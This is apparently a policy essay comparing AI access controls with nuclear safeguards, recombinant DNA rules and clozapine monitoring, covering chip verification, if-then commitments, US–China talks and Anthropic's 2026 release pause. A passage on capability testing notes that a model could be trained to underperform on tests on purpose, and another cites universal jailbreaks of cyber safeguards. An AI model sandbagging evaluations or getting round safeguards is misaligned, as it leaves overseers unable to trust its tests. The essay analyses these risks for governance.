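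Secrecy did not last long. Soviet spies had got inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in October 1952. The secrecy rules still kept American companies and friendly countries from developing nuclear power together.

Early in 1953, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy a hundred of the largest American cities in a surprise attack (Sokolski, 2024, *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*). That August, the Soviets tested a weapon about 25 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In December, Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the two superpowers give nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace.

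Eisenhower hoped the Soviets would give away so much material that they could never build an arsenal large enough for a decisive attack. He hoped to do this without the inspections they had already refused. His chief nuclear adviser, Lewis Strauss, doubted that the contributions would be big enough to matter. The superpowers never made joint contributions, and both arsenals grew enormously.

The offer to other countries had much more effect. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies run reactors under licence, and let the government share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to military use. The historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that several people involved thought they could not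 stop the bomb from spreading anyway. Eisenhower also wanted to draw public attention away from nuclear weapons and to shape the new international order before anyone else did.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the bargain more general. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to get them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they could develop nuclear energy, with help from countries that already had it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

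The treaty combined two deals. Suppliers shared technology in exchange for safeguards, and the superpowers agreed to stop the bomb from spreading further. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the second deal became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan came too early, when only one country had the bomb.

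### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the treaty, safeguards work much like a financial audit:

1. The country declares all its nuclear material and describes the sites that hold it.
2. The operator of each site measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains.
3. The country sends these accounts to the IAEA.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with the operator's records, count items and take their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
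5. If the numbers don't match, the agency asks for an explanation. If it can't get a satisfactory one, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

For each accounting period, inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant rarely matches its records exactly, because no measurement is exact. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms a year and the measurements could be off by 1%, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms, so the owner could in principle take enough for a bomb without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts. At large plants, inspectors therefore also depend on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

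How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. For the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, which needs much more processing, it allows about a year.

Inspectors cannot find undeclared material by auditing what a country has declared. Iraq was under IAEA safeguards throughout the 1980s, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium even from a well-cleaned plant. Each country has to agree to the protocol separately, and some have not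 done so.

Röhrlich argues that governments built the system they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof one available. The IAEA still can't punish a country, and it relies on the Security Council to act on its reports.

### India's 1974 test

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but it did not have to admit IAEA inspectors to the reactor, and it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor. India called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation.

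The agreements had not settled whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful, and the suppliers had no good remedy once India had the plutonium and knew how to use it. They could refuse further supplies, but India could already run the reactor and separate the plutonium by itself.

Suppliers then tightened their rules. From 1975 seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London in a group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their 1978 guidelines banned any explosive use of their exports, required IAEA safeguards on them, and called for restraint in selling the most sensitive plants, those that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In 1992 the group began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear material before any major new sale.

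Supplier coordination mattered because without it a buyer could go to whichever supplier required the fewest safeguards. That coordination has since weakened. In 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 rule, largely because the United States wanted closer ties with India. Sokolski adds that China, Russia, the United States, South Korea and France now compete to sell reactors, partly for political influence and partly to keep their own reactor builders in business.

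### Does civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, blames Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program for spreading dangerous technology around the world. He lists four countries that used "peaceful" plants to make bombs (France, the Soviet Union, Britain and India) and eight others, from Sweden to Iraq, that tried to. The list overstates the case, because the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs before Eisenhower proposed the program, and most of the eight gave up. But India clearly benefited from the program, and so did several of the others.

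Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested statistically whether countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme or get the bomb. The study covered all countries and more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for factors such as a country's wealth and its conflicts with other countries, it found that those that had received help were more likely to do both, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that training and equipment make a bomb look cheaper and more achievable, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to try to build one.

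Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes from 1954 to 2000 and found a much weaker link between energy programmes and weapons than most people assume. Many countries that wanted a bomb started work on it before they had a power reactor. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country more capable of building weapons, but he thinks political pressures discourage it from doing so. Foreign governments watch such a country more closely, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. The country also depends on imported fuel and parts, so it has more to lose from sanctions.

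These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements to help and Miller counted energy programmes. An agreement might cover a research reactor, like India's, that makes plutonium but no electricity. Another country might run a large energy programme on imported fuel and never learn to enrich uranium. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) supports this distinction, finding that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they had received the most sensitive help, such as bomb designs or plants for making weapons material.

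All three authors had few cases, since only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and reclassifying two or three countries could change the results. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. And nobody can observe what would have happened without Atoms for Peace. Some countries might never have built a reactor, while others might have built one with no inspectors.

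The evidence supports offering electricity and medical isotopes much more freely than the equipment for making bomb material. The closest equivalent for AI is to offer other countries the use of a hosted model but not its weights or the means to train another.

### What could stand in for weapons-grade material?

Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and nuclear inspectors can tell the two apart with an instrument. In a blog series, Hatz and a co-author argue that AI has no obvious equivalent to this measurable difference, which makes it hard to trade access to benefits for limits on dangerous uses.

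Röhrlich thinks people exaggerate this difference. Most nuclear crises have been about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous activity. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes around two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a large civilian enrichment plant is most of the way to weapons-grade uranium. Diplomats had to negotiate a line for nuclear technology, and they could do the same for AI. They would still need something inspectors can measure, and there are three main candidates.

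Many of the works Hatz reviews favour controlling advanced chips, because they come from factories in only a few places and inspectors can count them. Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, which Hatz cites, argues that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than the checks that succeeded for nuclear weapons, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. But chips don't give off radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find than hidden uranium.

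A rough calculation shows what inspectors would look for. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and a developer is willing to train for 100 days.

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

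The largest site in the table uses as much electricity as a small town and would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. The smallest could fit in an ordinary office building. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades, but the computing needed to train an AI to a given capability keeps falling. At Epoch AI's best guess of the rate, a capability that requires the largest site could be trained at the smallest two years later, and counting chips would no longer detect it.

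A dangerous model's weights are closer to a finished weapon than to raw material, since whoever holds them can use them almost at once. But inspectors can't count copies of a file. Hatz notes that the danger of somebody publishing weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that publication could undermine controls on hardware.

The blog series proposes "if-then commitments", in which governments or developers would agree in advance on tests for dangerous abilities and on what must happen if a model passes one. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer would have to keep the weights private and vet anyone who wanted that kind of help. Everyone could continue developing AI until a model passed one of these tests.

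This targets the danger much more directly than a limit on chips does, and it gives countries less reason to feel that a rival is holding them back. Its weak point is the testing. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but if the model fails, the testers might just not have asked in the right way. Developers could also train a model to do badly on purpose. Capability tests are therefore best for deciding which safeguards a model needs, with chip counts as a backup that inspectors can use to see where powerful models might be coming from.

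### What can a leading country credibly offer?

In the 1950s the United States could offer reactors, fuel and training that few others could supply. Its AI companies now have something similar to offer because their best models are ahead of anyone else's. Several proposals would base a bargain on that lead. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and jointly denying chips and other essential inputs to countries that stay out. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, NPT+, a few countries would have the most advanced AI, accept rules on how they use it and share the benefits with the rest.

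Hosted access to a model suits the supplier better than exporting a reactor did. India could not have kept the plutonium if it had only rented time on a reactor in Canada. But the supplier's power to cut off access also makes the offer less valuable to the buyer, which might come to rely on a model to run its hospitals and tax offices and then lose it overnight.

Allied countries had reason to worry about this in 2026. Organisations from more than 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June. Ten days later, the US order shut foreigners out of Mythos 5, and only American organisations regained access at first. Anthropic announced that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", though the company was working with the government to add foreign partners.

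Even Britain lost its usual early access to American models, though its AI Security Institute had been finding weaknesses in them for years. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

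A short delay could be reasonable, since a new model may find flaws in American government systems, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But the policy also deprived the tiny American testing centre of useful help from experienced British testers. A better arrangement would let both governments test at the same time under the same secrecy rules. If the United States won't do this for one of its closest allies, other countries will expect even less from an American promise of access.

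Leicht expects the problem to get worse, because the Trump administration tends to use anything other countries need as leverage in unrelated disputes. He suggests that allies make it more expensive to cut them off. An allied government could offer an American company cheap electricity for a data centre in return for a contract guaranteeing access to the company's best models. If the company broke the contract, it would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against any US government order to do so.

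This might deter a slow tightening of the rules, but it would not have helped much in June, when Anthropic had only hours to respond. An agreement also can't release a company from its duty to obey American law. And Leicht himself notes that many countries have not started making their data centres secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights.

The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan so that a country that follows the safeguards rules can still get fuel if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI equivalent might be a set of data centres in several allied countries, running a slightly older model that no single government could turn off. This would keep essential services running but would be of little use to a security team that needs the newest model. Each site would also give thieves another chance to steal the weights, so the reserve should hold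 only models whose abilities are already fairly common.

A simpler improvement is for the United States to agree with its allies beforehand on the grounds for cutting off their access, and to give some notice except in an emergency. Canada and India's disagreement over what "peaceful" meant arose only after India's nuclear explosion. An access agreement for AI should settle such terms before anyone depends on the access.

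Competition limits what Washington can ask for in return for access. A country that dislikes American conditions can download a Chinese model that is several months behind and run it without permission. That is a much better alternative than a country without a nuclear supplier had in 1960. The American offer is strongest for the newest cyber defence tools, where a few months can matter a lot, and weakest for ordinary office work.

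### China's draft export rules

China may soon make its own technology somewhat harder to get. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require permission for others, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

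| Treatment under the draft | AI technologies and uses |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data; AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems |
| Permission needed | Other important large models; design technology for some advanced AI chips; voiceprint recognition |
| Simpler licensing | Open-source exports; Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad |
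| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or papers; use through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

China's commerce ministry said the rules were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by AI that can write and modify malicious software without human help, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also said that most AI technology would remain free to export. The government also has commercial motives, since officials and analysts quoted by Global Times talk about stopping core technologies from leaking out. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

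Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the rules are final, exporters have to register certain transfers. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account linked to Chinese state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that the government was not trying to stop open-weight releases, at least by leading companies.

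The draft treats hosted use and technology transfer differently, as American export law did before June 2026. A foreigner could use a controlled Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need permission to install it on a foreign customer's computers. This distinction makes sense for safety because the Chinese operator of a hosted model could still cut off an attacker. The draft could also matter for a future international deal. If China requires a licence before developers publish the weights of an important new model, it will have a legal way to hold back a dangerous one. The benefit depends on how officials use this power, since granting licences automatically would not hold back any model.

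The exemption for published technology is unavoidable, because an export control on weights that anyone can already download would burden only the people who obey it.

### What the United States and China might agree on

Atoms for Peace was an offer from a supplier to its customers, which makes it a poor guide for dealing with China. China can train its own AI models and has little reason to accept inspections in return for using American ones. A better precedent is the interest the United States and the Soviet Union shared in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

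The two countries have shown some sign of that interest. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing. A criminal group with a powerful open-weight model could attack hospitals in either country, no matter who published it.

At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel to discuss serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China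 and the US agree* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the United States would raise the subject again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He hoped to build the incident channel and exchange standards for testing models, as 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports. Gilad Abiri went further in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

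Such a rule would be more useful than an incident channel, because a warning after somebody has published dangerous weights comes too late. But the United States is in a weak position to propose one, because its own review process is voluntary and secret and leaves out open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the process "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Officials have also considered trade blacklists, official warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, but none of these would stop a criminal.

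Even sharing safety methods can be difficult. Hatz cites Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing methods for complex technologies takes close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal secrets in the process. A test for dangerous cyber abilities might reveal which attacks the testers know how to carry out. Hatz also describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which better safety measures can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. In the model, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and the leading American and Chinese developers are only months apart.

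A realistic first agreement would be narrow. Biology is probably the best subject, since neither government gains much if terrorists obtain a new virus, and developers make little money from helping people create one. Each country could require its developers to test their models for a short list of biological abilities, to keep private the weights of any model that has them, and to tell the other government if those weights leak. Neither country would have to slow its most profitable work or admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

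Cyber abilities would be much harder to include. Both countries' intelligence services want them, ordinary programmers use them in their daily work, and open-weight models already have many of them. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach any broad agreement until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like and why restraint would benefit them.

That could change quickly after a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans that would normally seem naive, because people were frightened of the bomb. The Baruch Plan still failed, and Röhrlich warns against the simple story that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But diplomats will be better able to use such a moment if they have already worked out tests and inspection methods.

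### What an international body could check

An "IAEA for AI" is a popular proposal, but Hatz finds that most works discussing it stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than international organisations do, and private companies do most of the development. Inspectors could still use existing tools to check some promises, if countries let them in.

| Promise | What inspectors could check today | What they could miss |
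|---|---|---|
| Declare all large data centres | Chips on site, sales records, satellite images and electricity use | Small sites, smuggled chips and chips from secret factories |
| Keep training runs below a limit | The operator's logs, compared with power use | False logs, or one run split between several sites |
| Keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models | The published model itself | Abilities that appear only after further training or better prompting |
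| Test hosted models before release | The developer's tests, and the body's own if it gets access | A stronger model that the developer uses only internally |
| Keep weights secure | Networks, locks and staff permissions | A copy that has already left the building |
| Report serious incidents | Reports, compared with public evidence and victims' accounts | Incidents that the developer hides or never notices |

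The biggest gap in verification is what happens inside a data centre. Inspectors could confirm that a building contains 30,000 chips, but the same chips might run an existing model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Power use gives some clues, but to be certain, inspectors would need to see the code and data, which developers guard as trade secrets and governments may treat as military secrets. Researchers are working on chips that could prove what kind of work they had done without revealing the details, but a treaty could not rely on them yet, and older chips would lack the feature.

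An international body couldn't prove that a country has no secret AI project, just as the IAEA could not in Iraq. It could make such a project harder to hide, particularly one that needed tens of thousands of chips. But it would probably learn of a small model with a dangerous ability only after somebody had used or published the model.

The body could start with open-weight models, since it can download and test them without anyone's permission. Britain's institute already does this with Chinese models and publishes the results. If Chinese and American scientists ran the same tests together, both governments would find it harder to dismiss the findings. This would also let them practise cooperating on models that contain no secrets before trying it on models that do.

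## Widening, narrowing and withdrawing access over time

The first rules for a new technology are based partly on guesses about how dangerous it is, so some will be too strict and others too loose. In the 1970s, biologists and US officials wrote strict rules for a new kind of genetic experiment, then dropped most of them within about six years.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is a technique for moving genes between species. For example, a scientist cuts a gene out of a frog cell, joins it to a small loop of bacterial DNA and puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

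In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists complied voluntarily, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, then took over the rules. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, and Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe these steps:

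| Date | Change | Who decided | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | A voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments | Berg's group | Plausible dangers, but no known harm |
| February 1975 | Most work could resume with precautions | About 150 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California | Expert judgement and a little laboratory data |
| June 1976 | Detailed rules for each type of experiment | NIH's director, advised by a committee of scientists | Still mostly conjecture |
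| December 1978 | Weaker precautions, some exemptions and a procedure for further changes | NIH, after public hearings | Two expert reviews of the risks |
| 1979–1982 | Further loosening, with changes about every three months | NIH, advised by a broader committee | New experiments, and years of work without a known accident |

The 1976 guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary hospital laboratory (P1) to one where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets (P4). Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory, for instance because they needed a nutrient that is scarce in nature. The guidelines required more of both for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and banned some experiments altogether.

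At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. In January 1978, virologists meeting in Ascot, England, concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH put most of their recommendations into the December revision.

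Direct tests took longer, partly because of the rules. European scientists put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and measured how well it infected mouse cells. None of the combinations they tested was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, but the project took two years, and its results came after the main relaxation of the rules. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, later wrote that the Asilomar restrictions had hampered efforts to assess the risks. Regulators who restrict a technology should therefore exempt, or at least speed up, research that could show whether the restriction is needed.

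Competition between countries also helped loosen the rules. By the end of 1977, French officials had approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory that would have required a P4 laboratory in the United States. A European adviser told NIH's public hearing about such differences, and the *New York Times* reported them. The advisers were mostly molecular biologists who wanted to do this research, so they had an interest in looser rules. The evidence supported loosening the rules, but competition would have created the same pressure even if the evidence hadn't.

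The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was their lack of a clear revision procedure, more than their strictness. He estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. After 1978, anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, the committee voted, and an official announced the decision and the reasons for it.

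### What Asilomar left out

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) describes an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, that reached the conference on its third day. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

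*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Berg seems to have chosen most of the delegates himself. Matthew Meselson, a geneticist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not among them. According to *Asilomar Conference*, some participants wanted an explicit ban on such weapons and public input on the ethics of the research. The conference dealt with laboratory accidents instead. This was a serious gap, because containment rules meant for careless scientists don't protect people from a government that wants to make a weapon.

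A review by members of the public could still favor allowing recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and no member knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under NIH's rules with a few additions. NIH later added more non-scientists to its own committee.

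Vermeer suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but potentially very dangerous. Most genetic engineering researchers depended on federal grants, so NIH could punish violations by restricting funding, as it did after Martin Cline of UCLA tried genetic engineering on two patients without permission in 1980. AI regulators lack this advantage because the largest AI developers don't need grants. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than people feared, but AI's hacking abilities grew faster than many expected, so AI regulators need a quick way to tighten rules as well as loosen them.

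### Clozapine

The FDA took much longer to loosen its rules on clozapine, the only drug it has approved for schizophrenia that other medicines fail to control. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026) recount in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* that 17 patients in Finland developed an extreme form of it in 1975, and 8 died. The FDA approved the drug in 1989 with compulsory monitoring. Patients had blood tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. The final version of the programme, which began in 2015, required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and pharmacists to check a patient's blood count before supplying the drug.

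In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14–1 to end the programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports testimony that delays in getting clozapine had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and some suicide attempts. The FDA stopped expecting people to comply in February 2025 and formally ended the programme in June.

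The FDA (2025) asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they tested patients' blood. Using studies covering 20 years of treatment, it found that the risk was greatest in the first few months but never disappeared, and that doctors knew much more about it. The FDA therefore kept its advice to test patients and its strongest warning on the label, but stopped requiring pharmacists to withhold the drug if there was no test result.

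In a national survey, two-thirds of the doctors who responded thought the programme's good points outweighed its bad ones, according to *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*. But the survey covered doctors who prescribed clozapine, so it missed any who had avoided the drug because of the paperwork. A regulator that asks only approved users about its rules will likewise miss anyone the rules discouraged from applying.

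The FDA could also have loosened the rules in stages, by dropping the compulsory checks for long-term patients years earlier and keeping them for new ones. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites research showing that the risk becomes minimal after a year, and that testing every three months from then on was as safe as monthly testing.

Preusch and colleagues found that the average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose gradually after the FDA's announcement, from about 10 to 15 per 10,000 patients a month. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average number of new patients fell from 154 to 140 a month, as the database covered far fewer people who could have started the drug. Only about 7% of the patients in the study were taking clozapine, although an estimated 20–30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit. The study also didn't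 measure whether more patients developed neutropenia, which the FDA needs to know before it can call the change a success. Many isotretinoin patients skipped required tests when nobody enforced them.

### Tools for changing the rules

If-then commitments set out in advance what must happen if a model passes a certain test. They can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Amodei's November proposals include one for governments, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

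A useful commitment also says who does the testing, what result counts and how soon somebody must act. For example:

- If outside testers find a universal jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards, the developer blocks the affected requests within 24 hours. It restores them once the same testers have spent a week failing to get through.
- If government testers find that a downloadable model matches a restricted one at finding software flaws, the developer opens that ability to all verified users within 30 days, or publishes its reasons for refusing.

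A company can rewrite its own commitments when they become inconvenient, so the most important ones belong in a law or a contract. Because nobody can list every danger in advance, someone also needs the power to act on the ones that weren't foreseen.

In a staged release, a developer admits a few users, looks for problems and then admits more. Small early stages reveal little about rare misuse. If 1,000 users cause no serious incident, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If the developer then admits a million similar users, as many as 3,000 could misuse the model. The public may also behave worse than the first users, whom the developer chose because it trusted them. A first stage is more useful for finding faults in the model and wrongful refusals than for predicting misuse.

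**Expiry dates.** If a restriction ends on a fixed date, anyone who wants to keep it has to make the case again. NIH took a similar approach in its 1978 guidelines, suggesting that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. But an overworked office may miss the deadline and let the restriction lapse, so a rule that prevents irreversible harm should stay in force until somebody decides to lift it.

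**Recall powers.** A recall works best if the developer can withdraw one ability, one tier or one group of users instead of shutting everyone out, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Developers should practise smaller recalls and keep an older model ready, so that a hospital relying on the new model still has one to use.

The rules should set dates for reviewing restrictions, because people who benefit from a restriction, or are used to it, seldom ask for a review. NIH's three-month cycle would suit AI cyber abilities well. The adaptation buffer after Mythos Preview lasted only five to eight months, so a yearly review could easily have missed it.

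### Before publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only way of widening access that a developer can't reverse, so evidence is more useful before the release than after.

Suppose that publishing a model would bring $100 million of benefits a month, and that three more months of testing would have an 80% chance of revealing a dangerous ability if the model has one. Publishing a model with that ability would do $50 billion of harm. Waiting costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is more than 0.75%:

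0.8 × 0.0075 × $50 billion = $300 million

These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably wait even when it thinks the model is probably safe. The case for waiting is much weaker if someone else has published an equivalent model or is about to.

Before publishing the weights of a model at the frontier, a developer should have:

1. Test results from a version with its safeguards removed.
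2. Results after skilled outsiders have tried to bring out dangerous abilities with further training and better tools.
3. A comparison with the models people can already download, to show what this one would add.
4. Several months of records from hosted use, including attempts at misuse that the safeguards blocked.
5. Evidence that defenders are ready for the abilities the model would spread, with some allowance for later techniques that make it stronger.

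If the third item shows that the model adds almost nothing, the developer can reasonably do less on the other items. If it shows a large increase in biological abilities, a good record as a hosted model is not enough, because the filters that produced that record would not protect the downloaded version.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Developers both widened and narrowed access during 2026. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August, while OpenAI had stopped offering its stronger cyber tier to individuals by late November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it believed more capable models required.

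Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage but treats the pause and a separate six-week delay as the same thing. The six weeks apply to training the next model, as Ortutay reports. Amodei described three measures:

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The misuse classifiers were not good enough | Classifiers that meet the company's standard for more capable models |
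| Training of its next model | To improve security and alignment | Enough progress by January; otherwise the delay may continue |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Testing was still under way | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |

The release pause is an if-then commitment with a vague condition. The passage Johnson quotes gives no date and no score that the classifiers must reach. Anthropic could make the pause easier to judge by publishing the highest miss rate and false-alarm rate it would accept, and how long outside attackers must fail before it releases a model. Evaluators from the testing group METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture already work inside the company, and they could say publicly whether the new classifiers meet the standard.

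Critics have reason to want outside confirmation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared earlier in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delays, so investors did not seem to expect them to do much harm. But Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which is harder to dismiss as publicity.

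How much misuse the pause prevents depends on other developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, Anthropic will face the same pressure to loosen its restrictions that NIH faced from Europe.

### Warning signs and responses

Whoever runs a managed-access programme should look for signs that it has become too loose or too strict. The responses here are suggestions.

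| Warning sign | What to check first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse rises among vetted users | Whether the rate per user has risen, or the programme has just grown or got better at detecting misuse | Suspend the accounts involved, recheck similar ones, and stop admitting people to that tier until the cause is clear |
| Honest applicants wait a long time | The typical wait, and the share of applicants who eventually get approval | Add reviewers, and move low-risk work to a tier with a quicker check |
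| An uncontrolled equivalent appears | Whether it matches the restricted model on the same tests, with safeguards off | Open the matched abilities to more defenders, and keep limits on the others |
| Applicants get refusals without reasons | A random sample of refusals, judged by someone who did not make the decisions | Give reasons, reopen doubtful cases and offer an appeal |
| A restriction outlives its reason | The original reason, and whether current evidence still supports it | End the restriction, and remove any technical weakness it left behind, as browser makers failed to do with export-grade encryption |

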